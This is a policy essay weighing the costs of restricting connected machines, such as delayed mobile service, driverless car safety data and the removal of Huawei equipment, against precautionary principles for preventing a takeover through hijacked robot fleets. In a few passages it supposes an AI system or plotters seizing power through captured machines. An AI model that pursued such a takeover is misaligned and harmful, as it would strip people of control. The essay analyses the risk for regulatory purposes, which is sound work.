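Cellular telephones were ready for use in the early 1970s, but service in the United States did not begin until 1983. The FCC, which controls the radio spectrum, could not decide whether to let AT&T, its rivals, or both provide the service. Meanwhile, customers in Scandinavia and Japan were already using equipment that AT&T had invented. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) puts the delay at seven to ten years and estimates what it cost American consumers.

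Hausman measured the loss as *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they actually pay. Using prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993, he estimated that a 1 per cent rise in price cut the number of subscribers by about 0.5 per cent. If demand keeps falling in a straight line at that rate, the last subscriber cancels when the price has risen by about 196 per cent. The average subscriber's surplus is half of that, or 98 per cent of the price. Americans spent about $24 billion a year on the service, so their surplus was also about $24 billion a year. Using a curved demand line, which allows for some users who would pay far more, Hausman estimated a surplus of $49.8 billion a year.

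He then estimated what consumers lost in 1983, when the service could already have been running for ten years. Assuming a price 50 per cent higher, because computer chips were more expensive then, he put the loss at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars. If the cruder phones of the time had also halved demand, the loss would have been $16.7 billion. His total for the whole delay is close to $100 billion.

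Two economists commented on the paper when it appeared. Ariel Pakes distrusted the statistical model but found the lower figures believable, since the business user who valued a mobile phone most would surely have paid more than $100 a month. He noted that the estimate would be higher if it included the phone companies' lost profits and any inventions that firms abandoned because they expected similar delays. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, gave two reasons for a lower estimate. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so an earlier service might have cost well over 50 per cent more. The FCC's earlier plan would also have given the spectrum to a single operator, so the delay brought customers some competition.

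In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T offer voice messaging because it feared that AT&T would subsidise the new service from local phone bills. Customers had to wait until about 1990, and Hausman estimates the loss at $1.27 billion a year. He complains that regulators never compared this loss with the harm they were trying to prevent. Rosston replied that the refusal may have been a way to press the phone companies to open their networks to competitors, which might have been worth more, but he had no figure for that benefit. Hausman had testified for local phone companies in a related case, but his complaint is fair. It would also apply to a regulator that capped robots without estimating the cost of the cap.

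Hausman also points out that keeping a product off the market costs consumers far more than raising its price. The table below shows this for a straight-line demand curve on which a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by 0.5 per cent, about the same as for mobile phones. The numbers for robots or cars would differ.

| Limit on a new machine | Share of buyers' surplus that remains |
|---|---|
| A security measure that raises the price by 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
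| A cap at a fifth of sales, at the old price, for the buyers who value the machine most | 36 per cent |
| The same cap, with buyers chosen by lottery | 20 per cent |
| The same cap, with permits sold to the highest bidders | 4 per cent |
| A complete ban | None |

In the auction, a further 32 per cent of the surplus goes to whoever sells the permits. If the government sells them, it can spend the money on the public, so society as a whole loses no more than in the second row.

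### Lives that driverless cars could save

Delaying some machines also means more people die. The best evidence comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and takes its human crash rates from police reports and state mileage figures. Waymo, which did the analysis itself, says its cars had 79 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports reductions of 92 per cent for crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent for crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

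*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the same conclusion. Federal rules made driverless-car companies report even a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. To make the records comparable, the researchers kept only the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, such as any in which an airbag opened.

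Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower for all these crashes and 81 per cent lower for those with injuries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. There were so few crashes that, allowing for chance alone, the true overall reduction could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 per cent.

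A buyer who cannot get a driverless car will often buy a new ordinary one, which may have automatic emergency braking. Comparing Waymo with all human drivers might therefore overstate the safety benefit lost under a cap, though apparently not by much. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average for all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models with driver-assistance systems, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises an earlier insurance study.

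Other results are less favourable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding of 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles or cars with driver assistance. Crashes were less likely than with human drivers in most situations, but several times more likely at dawn and dusk and about twice as likely in turns. The study is weaker evidence about Waymo because it mixed driverless cars with cars that a person supervises. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot work out the other companies' crash rates.

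There is little evidence yet on deaths. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so human drivers would probably have had no more than one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Waymo now claims 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers over 220 million miles, or 45 fewer in all, according to EVwire. A cap on driverless cars would so far have led to dozens more such crashes rather than thousands, because there are still few of these cars.

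### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Researchers have to use a model to estimate the stakes once driverless cars are common. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes one that calculates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user has to supply assumptions such as how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and how fast people adopt them, because the model does not predict these.

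RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves modelled. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and drive 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars drive 80 per cent of all miles after 30 years. The early cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070 and the late ones 580,000, so waiting results in about 520,000 more deaths. An early start saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 futures, and in the long term in all of them.

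The early start is better for two reasons. First, the cars learn from driving, so they improve faster when more of them are on the road. Second, a fleet takes decades to replace, so a late start leaves human drivers on the road for longer. The second reason is solid, but the first depends on how much the cars learn from public roads that they couldn't learn from simulations or a small test fleet. RAND also notes that more than 90 per cent of crashes involve human error, but IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* found that better perception and the absence of drunk or sleeping drivers would prevent only about a third. To avoid the rest, the cars would have to drive more cautiously than people want to. Waymo's injury record suggests that a taxi company can achieve much of this, though private owners may be less willing to accept such cautious driving.

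Kalra thinks the right moment for regulators to admit driverless cars lies between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband ran a company that makes driverless vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.) She warns that one bad crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry. A hijacking of thousands of cars would cause a much larger backlash, so security measures that prevent it may also protect the lives that driverless cars would save later.

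A cap on the number of self-driving cars could lead to even more deaths than a delay, because it could last indefinitely. Suppose the cars are 90 per cent safer than human drivers and would drive 80 per cent of all miles without a cap. They would prevent 72 per cent of road deaths, or about 27,000 a year at the American level of 2016. If a cap held them to 20 per cent of miles, they would prevent only about 7,000. A regulator would have to weigh the additional 20,000 or so deaths a year against the reduced chance of a hijacking.

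### Keeping the safety gains without the connection

Limits on connection would do far less harm if self-driving cars can drive safely without a link, and for the most part they can. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe a service with no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". The computer that brakes for a pedestrian is in the car. A live link provides bookings, road closures and advice from staff in ambiguous situations.

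A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that this advice can matter. Waymo's cars can cross a junction with dark traffic lights, but some of them sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A car without any link would have to cross without confirmation or pull over. This would mostly be inconvenient, though a car that stops in the wrong place can also delay an ambulance.

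Updates matter more to safety than the live link does. Kalra and Groves include "upgradeability", the extent to which cars already on the road can improve, among the inputs to their model. In RAND's early-start future, driverless cars go from 10 to 90 per cent safer in 15 years, a little over five percentage points a year if progress is steady. A limit on updates would therefore reduce safety more the further it made cars lag behind the newest software. The table again assumes that there would be 37,000 road deaths a year without driverless cars, and that these cars drive 80 per cent of miles while they are still improving.

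| How cars get new software | Average lag | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| By radio, at once | None | None |
| By cable, once a month | At most a month | At most 130 |
| Never after sale | Six years, if the average car is that old | About 9,500 |

Banning all updates would give up much of the benefit, but requiring updates to be made by cable would give up very little, particularly for taxis that return to a depot to charge every day. Engineers could collect driving data through the same cable, so the cars would still learn from experience. A monthly schedule leaves security flaws open for longer, as the study of update delays by Di Tizio and colleagues found for office computers.

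Frequent updates also have a disadvantage for safety. *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, points out that after an update, the miles a car has driven may no longer be evidence of how safe it is. If a company changes its software every week, regulators are judging a version that has hardly been on the road. Slower updates would give each version time to build up a record before it reaches the whole fleet.

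### Removing equipment after installation

If a government decides that machines are dangerous only after they are installed, it has to pay to remove them. In December 2020, Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small American phone companies, many of them rural, replace network equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. The FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, so at first it could repay most companies only about 40 per cent of what they needed. The companies had roughly 24,000 pieces of equipment to remove, so the approved costs averaged more than $200,000 per piece, including replacement and labour.

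The original plan gave each company a year to finish after its first payment, but many needed extensions. In 2024 the FCC's chairwoman told Congress that about 40 per cent of the companies couldn't complete the work without more money. That December, four years after the first grant, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Meanwhile, equipment that the government considered a national security threat stayed in use, partly because its owners couldn't afford to remove it.

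Not installing Huawei's equipment would have cost less than installing and then replacing it, but it would have meant paying competitors' higher prices. Suppose a company can buy a network from a distrusted maker for $10 million or a trusted one for $13 million. If it buys the cheap network and soon has to replace it, it pays $25 million in total: $10 million for the first network, $13 million for the second and perhaps $2 million to swap them. That is nearly twice the cost of buying the trusted network at the start. On these invented figures, the cheap network has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a removal order is below one in five. The gap is smaller if the order comes late, because the company would soon have had to replace the old equipment anyway.

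The phone company makes this choice without counting the harm that a hijacker could do to others. If it also expects the government to pay for removing the machines, it has little reason to avoid a risky supplier. A government that intends to act should therefore say so before most of the machines are sold.

Public agencies that used Chinese drones faced the same problem with less help. In 2023 Florida barred its police, fire and other public bodies from using drones whose makers the state had not approved. This grounded most of their fleets, which came from the Chinese company DJI. Press reports put the value of the grounded drones at about $200 million, and the state offered $25 million towards replacements. Agencies complained that the approved models cost more and did less.

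In 2019, the US Department of the Interior grounded about 800 drones that were made in China or contained Chinese parts, to reduce the risk of spying. It made exceptions for emergencies such as wildfires, but it stopped buying drones that start controlled burns, the small fires that clear dry vegetation before it can feed a large one. An internal memo that became public in 2020 warned that firefighters would have to start these burns from crewed aircraft instead. The precaution therefore increased the risk to people in helicopters.

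### When the substitute does more harm

The same thing happened on a much larger scale when Germany gave up nuclear power. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the German government shut down eight of its 17 reactors within months and scheduled the rest to close. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated the cost of the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*.

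"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" used a statistical model, trained on hourly data from individual plants, to estimate what each German power station would have produced if the closed reactors had stayed open. Comparing these estimates with actual output showed that coal-fired stations and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The study's 2019 version attributed about 1,100 additional deaths a year to air pollution from the extra coal burned. It put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from those deaths. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths.

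Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha compared the harm from the extra coal Germany burned with what the country gained by avoiding nuclear accidents and waste, and found the gain far smaller. The gain is the hardest part to estimate, because serious nuclear accidents are so rare. The harm from a hijacked robot fleet would be even harder to estimate, since there has never been one. Their estimate of the harm from coal is more reliable. That harm also depends on timing, because a country with enough wind and solar power to replace its reactors would not have burned the extra coal.

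What society loses by limiting connected machines depends on what people would use instead. Paper ballots replaced Dutch voting computers and harmed nobody. The substitute for driverless cars is human drivers, who already kill tens of thousands of Americans every year. A warehouse without robots needs people to lift the boxes, which causes back injuries. A refrigerator without an internet connection keeps food just as cold. Refrigerators are the easiest of these machines to disconnect, but disconnecting them would also protect society least from a takeover.

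When connected technology is held back, the harm done by what people use instead is easy to overlook because it is familiar. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian makes the national news, but a human driver who kills one may not make the local paper. If a regulator allowed a driverless fleet and an attacker hijacked it, people would blame the regulator. If the regulator capped the number of driverless cars, few people would blame it for deaths caused by the human drivers who stayed on the road as a result.

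### Who pays

Estimates of total cost do not show who bears it. Pakes criticised Hausman's method for treating all customers as one average consumer, so it cannot show who lost most from the delay. With driverless cars, the people who stand to gain most include those who cannot drive. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says the technology could help people with disabilities, older people and communities where owning a car is too expensive, among others. If driverless cars are delayed, someone who can drive loses some free time, while a blind person may have to pay for an expensive taxi, get a lift from a relative or stay at home.

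Robots that help people wash or get out of bed could make a similar difference to someone who cannot find or afford a carer. There is much less evidence for this than for driverless cars, because few such robots are in use. The weaker grip that Vermeer and colleagues propose for elder-care robots could make them safer for the user, but a limit that left a robot too weak to lift anyone would remove the main reason to have it.

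How a cap shares out the permitted machines matters as much as how many it allows. In the straight-line example, selling permits for a fifth of the machines to the highest bidders raises the price to 2.6 times its old level, so a $20 journey would cost $52. Disabled people have lower incomes than average, so many of them would be outbid by customers who need the service less.

Some of the harm from holding back connected technology falls on people who would never have bought it. Pedestrians benefit when other people's cars stop in time, contrary to Geer's argument that risk passes along chains of dependence but benefit does not. If Waymo's figures hold for other makers, a cap would leave pedestrians and cyclists in more danger. Rural phone customers didn't choose Huawei's equipment, but they could lose coverage if their local company can't pay to replace it. Taxi and lorry drivers, though,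 would keep work that driverless vehicles might take.

A government could exempt services for the people a cap would hurt most. The exemption would have to cover vehicles with ramps and, for some passengers, staff to help them board, since a driverless taxi has nobody to fold a wheelchair. Exempting these services needn't add much danger. Even 2,500 scattered stopped cars left most streets open in the Manhattan simulations, so a city could run several hundred accessible driverless cars on a separate network without letting a hijacker block its streets by stopping cars at random.

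## When does the precautionary principle justify such a limit?

Nobody has ever seized a country with captured machines, so a regulator who has worked out the cost of limiting connected machines still doesn't know how likely the limit is to prevent a takeover. In such cases, precautionary principles permit or require action against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Some versions might support banning robots from homes, while others would barely support changing how robots receive their software.

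### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. A harm condition sets how bad the feared outcome must be, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence for it is needed, and a remedy follows when a case meets both. A rule for robots might require a maker to divide its fleet among separate networks if an attacker could capture 100,000 robots at once and a laboratory has demonstrated the method on a real robot. If the rule required only that someone could imagine the method, it would restrict far more products.

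The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a weak version and a strong one. The weak version, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this version, robot makers couldn't defeat a rule on update channels just by pointing out that nobody has hijacked a fleet, but a government could still do nothing because it thought the rule too expensive.

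The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, goes further by calling for precautionary measures even where cause and effect are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity, so robot makers would have to show that their products were safe before selling them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics often take this to require absolute certainty, whereas defenders mean proof to some agreed threshold.

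The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If a robot is legal until someone proves it dangerous, its maker has a reason not to search for flaws. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that regulators present some evidence of a serious threat and makers supply information about the product. The FCC's exemption process for foreign robots is already partly similar, since applicants must identify who is responsible for software updates.

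### Avoiding the worst outcome

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, offered a version in 2006 that falls between these two. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually too cautious. For example, it favors an option worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

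Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. First, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. Second, the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Third, the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Fourth, those outcomes are realistic.

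A rapid takeover would be unacceptable to almost everyone, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. How much people care about the gains depends on the machine. Most could do without a refrigerator's internet connection, but someone who needs help getting out of bed might care a great deal about having a robot.

Gardiner's principle also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome. A limit on connected machines cannot guarantee one, because an AI system or a group of plotters might take over without capturing any machines. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example with the same structure, in which a lake seems to be dying and a chemical treatment would do some harm to the animals that drink from it. The treatment might save the lake, the lake might recover without it, or the lake might die regardless. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss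 of 12 and the side effects as a loss of 5. The table uses his numbers, with a takeover in place of the lake's death and the harm from a limit in place of the side effects.

| | Only a limit would prevent a takeover | No takeover would happen anyway | A takeover would succeed despite the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the limit | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do without it | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors having no limit, because a takeover plus the burden of the limit is worse than a takeover alone. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, favors the limit. An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome any option could have produced in the same circumstances. The limit's largest regret is 5, the burden of a precaution that turned out to be useless. The largest regret without the limit is 7, for a takeover that the limit would have prevented.

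Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he would leave the lake untreated. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it can justify a precaution that may not work, as long as the damage from going without it is large enough. Their rule gives the more sensible answer for connected machines. Even if a takeover counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 12, maximin would still rule out the limit, because the worst case would be a loss of 1,005 with the limit and 1,000 without it.

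Gardiner's conditions avoid this result, because his principle doesn't apply when the cautious option also has an unacceptable worst case. The principle could still support a limit on machines if it were combined with measures against other routes to power, such as bribery and biological weapons. It could also support a limit aimed at attackers who have no other route, which is more often true of human plotters than of a superintelligence.

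Some philosophers doubt that precaution has a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases, and argues that a few practices from navigation match them better. It also rejects ranking precautions from weak to strong. On that view, a spare stock of fuel, a manual valve and a divided network are different kinds of caution, and a regulator would choose among them based on the particular danger.

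### Catastrophe and ruin

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. The first is that when a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The second is that when a harm is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. One of his reasons is that people often underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely disaster. For example, a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of happening and would kill 10 million people causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year, though most people would never see it. Another reason is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

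Sunstein's catastrophe principle allows costs to be weighed, so it would support a cheap limit much more readily than a ban. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) disregard costs where the danger is *ruin*, the total and irreversible failure of a system. If an action might cause severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide, they would forbid it until its safety was nearly certain.

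Taleb and colleagues argue that a risk of ruin that looks reasonable in any single year is unacceptable as a permanent policy, because the chance of ruin grows as the risk is repeated. If a society runs a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin every year, the chance that it is ruined within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent. Within 1,000 years it is 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not work here, since the harm from ruin may be infinite.

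"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" confines the principle to harms that can spread through a whole system. It applies the principle to genetically modified crops, whose genes might spread, but accepts nuclear power on a small scale because the damage from an accident would stay local. For robots, the same reasoning favours dividing fleets among separate networks, because 10 million robots on one update channel could cause a national disaster, while 10,000 on an isolated network could cause a local one.

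The case for treating a takeover as ruin has two weak points. A risk adds up to near-certain ruin only if it persists. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year as defences improve, the total risk over all time stays below 2 per cent. A takeover might also be reversible, since people have overthrown many dictators, though a coup that used hijacked robots could become permanent if the robots kept doing the work of the army and police.

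If ruin is treated as an infinite loss, the expected-loss calculation also gives no reason to adopt a limit that reduces the chance of ruin without eliminating it. If a limit cuts that chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss is infinite with or without the limit. Comparing the probabilities of ruin directly is simpler, but a regulator then has to count any chance that the limit itself leads to ruin, for instance by leaving a country less able to resist an invader.

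### When precaution forbids itself

This is a case of the best-known objection to strong precautionary principles, which Sunstein raised in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). If a principle requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health or the environment, it also forbids that regulation, because regulating creates risks too. For example, without driverless cars, human drivers go on killing people, and closing Germany's nuclear plants led to deaths from coal pollution. Sunstein calls the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids acting, doing nothing and everything in between.

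A rule from the philosopher Martin Peterson excludes any option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. Suppose losing control of the country falls below that level. Allowing millions of connected robots could lead to this through a hijacking, and banning them could lead to it through defeat by a country that kept its robots. The rule therefore excludes both, leaving no option.

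Sunstein thinks people believe the strong principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value gains of the same size, they respond to dangers that come easily to mind, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. He would abandon the strong principle and keep narrower ones for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Under a narrower principle, the lifting injuries that warehouse robots would have prevented would not block a limit meant to prevent a takeover. But a narrower principle doesn't help when imposing the limit and not imposing it both carry a risk of catastrophe.

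The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the objection assumes both that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. But most versions of the principle require a severe threat, and in many past cases, such as asbestos, doing nothing was much riskier than acting.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answers the objection by applying two tests to precautions. A precaution passes his *consistency* test if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it under the same harm and knowledge conditions. His *efficiency* test then selects the least costly of the precautions that pass. To find a suitable version of the principle, a regulator chooses a safety target, counts any failure to reach it as the harm, and adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

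Suppose the aim is to stop any attacker from capturing more than 100,000 robots at once, and the proposed remedy is to divide each fleet among separate networks. If a harm only has to be conceivable to count, the remedy fails, because the equipment separating the networks might contain a flaw that opens all of them. If a harm must have been demonstrated on a real machine, the remedy can pass, because Ruter found that a maker could reach a bus's controls through its update link, and nobody has yet demonstrated a way through the separating equipment.

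Steel's tests require a regulator to hold the limit to the same standard as the machines. They don't determine which safety target to choose, though, and two governments with different targets could both follow Steel's procedure correctly and reach opposite policies. A government that feared hijackers would set a target for how many robots an attacker could capture, while one that feared a rival might set a target for how many robots its own industry could build.

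European law has similar tests. In a communication of February 2000, the European Commission set out how it would use the precautionary principle. Measures should be proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, and they shouldn't discriminate between comparable cases. They should be consistent with earlier measures in similar areas and based on an examination of the benefits and drawbacks of both acting and not acting. They are also provisional, so the authorities should review them as new evidence arrives and should be able to assign responsibility for producing that evidence.

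The communication deals with the environment and human, animal and plant health, so it would cover a takeover only by analogy. Even so, existing rules have weaknesses when judged by its conditions. The American robot rule treats a South Korean robot and an American one differently even if their update systems are identical, which looks like discrimination between comparable cases. The American ban on supersonic flight over land had no built-in review and stayed in force for half a century.

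### Which scenarios are realistic

Another objection is that a low standard of evidence would let any imagined catastrophe justify any limit. Someone could imagine a takeover by electric toothbrushes and demand a ban on them. Manson answered that mere possibility would justify too much, because people can just as easily imagine the remedy causing a catastrophe. For example, without connected toothbrushes, dentists might miss the first signs of a deadly new disease. Neither story should influence a regulator, but anyone who accepts the first because it is possible has no grounds for rejecting the second.

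Some writers argue that if a severe enough harm is scientifically plausible, its probability is almost irrelevant. This argument depends heavily on what counts as plausible. Gardiner asks only that a threat be credible. The bioethicist David Resnik would accept even a very unlikely threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. He judges those arguments partly by whether they fit what people already know, whether similar things have happened before, and how precise they are.

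A European court applied a similar test in 2002, when it ruled on Pfizer's 1999 challenge to an EU ban on adding one of its antibiotics to animal feed. The authorities feared that this use would make bacteria in people resistant. The court held that a precautionary measure can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk, but that the authorities needn't wait for the harm to fully materialise. It upheld the ban because there was scientific evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans.

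A regulator could instead ignore any threat below a fixed probability, such as one in a million per year. This rule works for small harms but handles the largest ones badly. If the harm were the death of all eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance each year would still mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of the probability, and the precautionary principle was used because nobody had one.

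Resnik's approach suits connected machines better if a regulator applies it to each step of the attack separately. The intrusion into thousands of household robots that American agencies cited is a precedent for outsiders gaining access to machines in people's homes. The CrowdStrike failure is a precedent for one fault reaching millions of machines quickly. The evidence that captured cars or appliances could disrupt a city or a power grid comes from simulations, and estimates of how many machines it would take differ among the grid studies.

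The last step, from disrupting a country to controlling it, has the least support. Small groups have carried out many coups, but none relied on hijacked machines. A coup in which plotters used hijacked vehicles to delay loyal troops would still resemble those earlier coups. An AI system ruling through household robots would need abilities that no robot on sale has shown. A regulator can therefore treat mass hijacking as a realistic threat now, and takeover by plotters who already have some forces as a plausible one. A law based on the threat of takeover through household robots alone is harder to justify.

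### A ban on general-purpose robots in homes

A ban on general-purpose robots in homes would allow robot vacuum cleaners but exclude humanoids and other machines that can take on new tasks. The ban meets the harm condition if the feared outcome is a takeover. It would also protect people who never agreed to the risk, since a hijacked robot could be sent next door. Protecting such people matters to some philosophers who base precaution on the principle that governments may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others.

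The knowledge condition is much more doubtful. Few households own such a robot, so there is no large fleet to capture, and robots like these would need abilities they don't yet have to help anyone keep control of a country. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how far better software alone could provide those abilities. If robots also need new hardware, regulators would have years of warning. An independent laboratory could test how much software alone can add by running the best available software each year on robots already on sale. If the same hardware went from folding laundry to repairing power lines or restraining a person, the case for acting early would be much stronger.

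A ban is also hard to justify under Steel's efficiency test, because weaker motors, independent checks on updates and separate networks might reach the same safety target while letting disabled people keep robots that help them. The ban would pass only if these less restrictive measures fell short. To test this, a government could hire a team equipped with advanced AI to break into several makers' update channels at the same time. If the team got into most of them within a week, dividing the fleet into separate networks would offer little protection and a ban would look more reasonable.

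The current evidence doesn't justify a permanent ban. A temporary ban would be easier to defend under the Commission's conditions, because sales are small and a review could be scheduled for after the test results. It would still need to exempt robots that provide care, because the people who depend on them would lose the most and have the fewest alternatives.

### Updates only by wire

Requiring robots and vehicles to take new software only through a cable addresses a threat with much better evidence. The CrowdStrike failure and the Yutong bus show that one channel can reach a huge number of machines, some of which can move. A regulator doesn't need to believe in AI takeover to act on this, because a criminal who stopped every car of one make would do serious harm.

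The dispute is over whether the principle can be applied consistently. Suppose the harm is the capture of 100,000 vehicles at once. Wireless updates make that possible, but so does a known flaw left unfixed. If owners of petrol cars had to visit a workshop for updates, and each month a tenth of the cars that still lacked a fix received it, more than half would still be vulnerable after six months. The principle could then be used to argue both for and against wired updates. Di Tizio and colleagues' findings on delayed updates make this a practical concern.

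The conflict almost disappears for robots that dock every night, since a fix reaches them within a day. Driverless taxis that return to a depot are similar. The rule is therefore easier to justify for these fleets than for privately owned cars, and a regulator could start with them. The regulator would also have to require an independent check at the charging station for the rule to serve its purpose.

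For private cars, it is still unclear whether an attacker could reach the controls by radio if remote updates were banned. If the radio has no path to the throttle, a distant attacker can't exploit a flaw in the throttle's software, so the fix can wait for the next service. If a path remains, the ban could make a mass hijacking more likely by delaying such fixes. Independent engineers can test each model by taking over the radio and trying to move the car. Makers whose cars fail could either separate the radio from the controls or keep fast remote updates and have several independent parties approve each one.

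### A duty to be able to run in isolation

The third measure would turn the Australian and American advice on isolation into a legal duty for waterworks, power companies and other essential services. Attacks on such services have already done harm on a small scale. Attackers have stopped a town's water pump in Minnesota, and the Colonial Pipeline's operators shut it down because they did not dare keep it running. It is still uncertain how long an attack could last and how widespread it could be, but even under the Rio Declaration, that kind of uncertainty is not a reason to wait.

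A duty to be able to disconnect takes little away from anyone in normal times, so it fits Gardiner's condition about gains unusually well. It is also what Chisholm and Clarke call a "dual purpose" policy, one that brings benefits even if the feared harm never comes. For example, a waterworks that can run without outside links can keep running through a telephone outage or a storm. The duty would make it harder for someone who had captured cars or robots to coerce a government by threatening the water supply, though it would not prevent the capture itself.

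Consistency is a smaller problem here than with updates. An isolated plant misses security fixes, and an attacker might provoke operators into disconnecting it needlessly, but customers still get water in both cases if the plant can really run on its own.

Efficiency is harder to judge. Changing factory passwords and adding firewalls would cost much less, but these measures do nothing once an intruder is inside or the telephone network is down. If the target is to survive that situation for three months, the duty may be the cheapest measure that meets it, but only if operators can find enough staff. A town with two water operators could comply formally and still fail in a real emergency.

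Regulators could test how long utilities can run offline by having a few of different sizes disconnect for two weeks, with outside help on call, and recording the hours people worked and what ran out. If the small utilities lasted only a few days, a uniform requirement to run offline for three months would be disproportionate for them. The law could then set a shorter period for small towns or pay for a shared pool of operators, and require the full three months only from utilities that supply large cities.

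## When do economic models favour slower adoption?

Sunstein's advice to pay for the option of preventing an irreversible harm raises the question of how much to pay. Economists first studied this question for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner deciding whether to develop wild land. The owner can still build after waiting but can't get the wilderness back after building. If the owner will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

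Economists call this benefit *option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. Let D be what the land will be worth later if the owner develops it and P what it will be worth if the owner preserves it, both uncertain today. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen,

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

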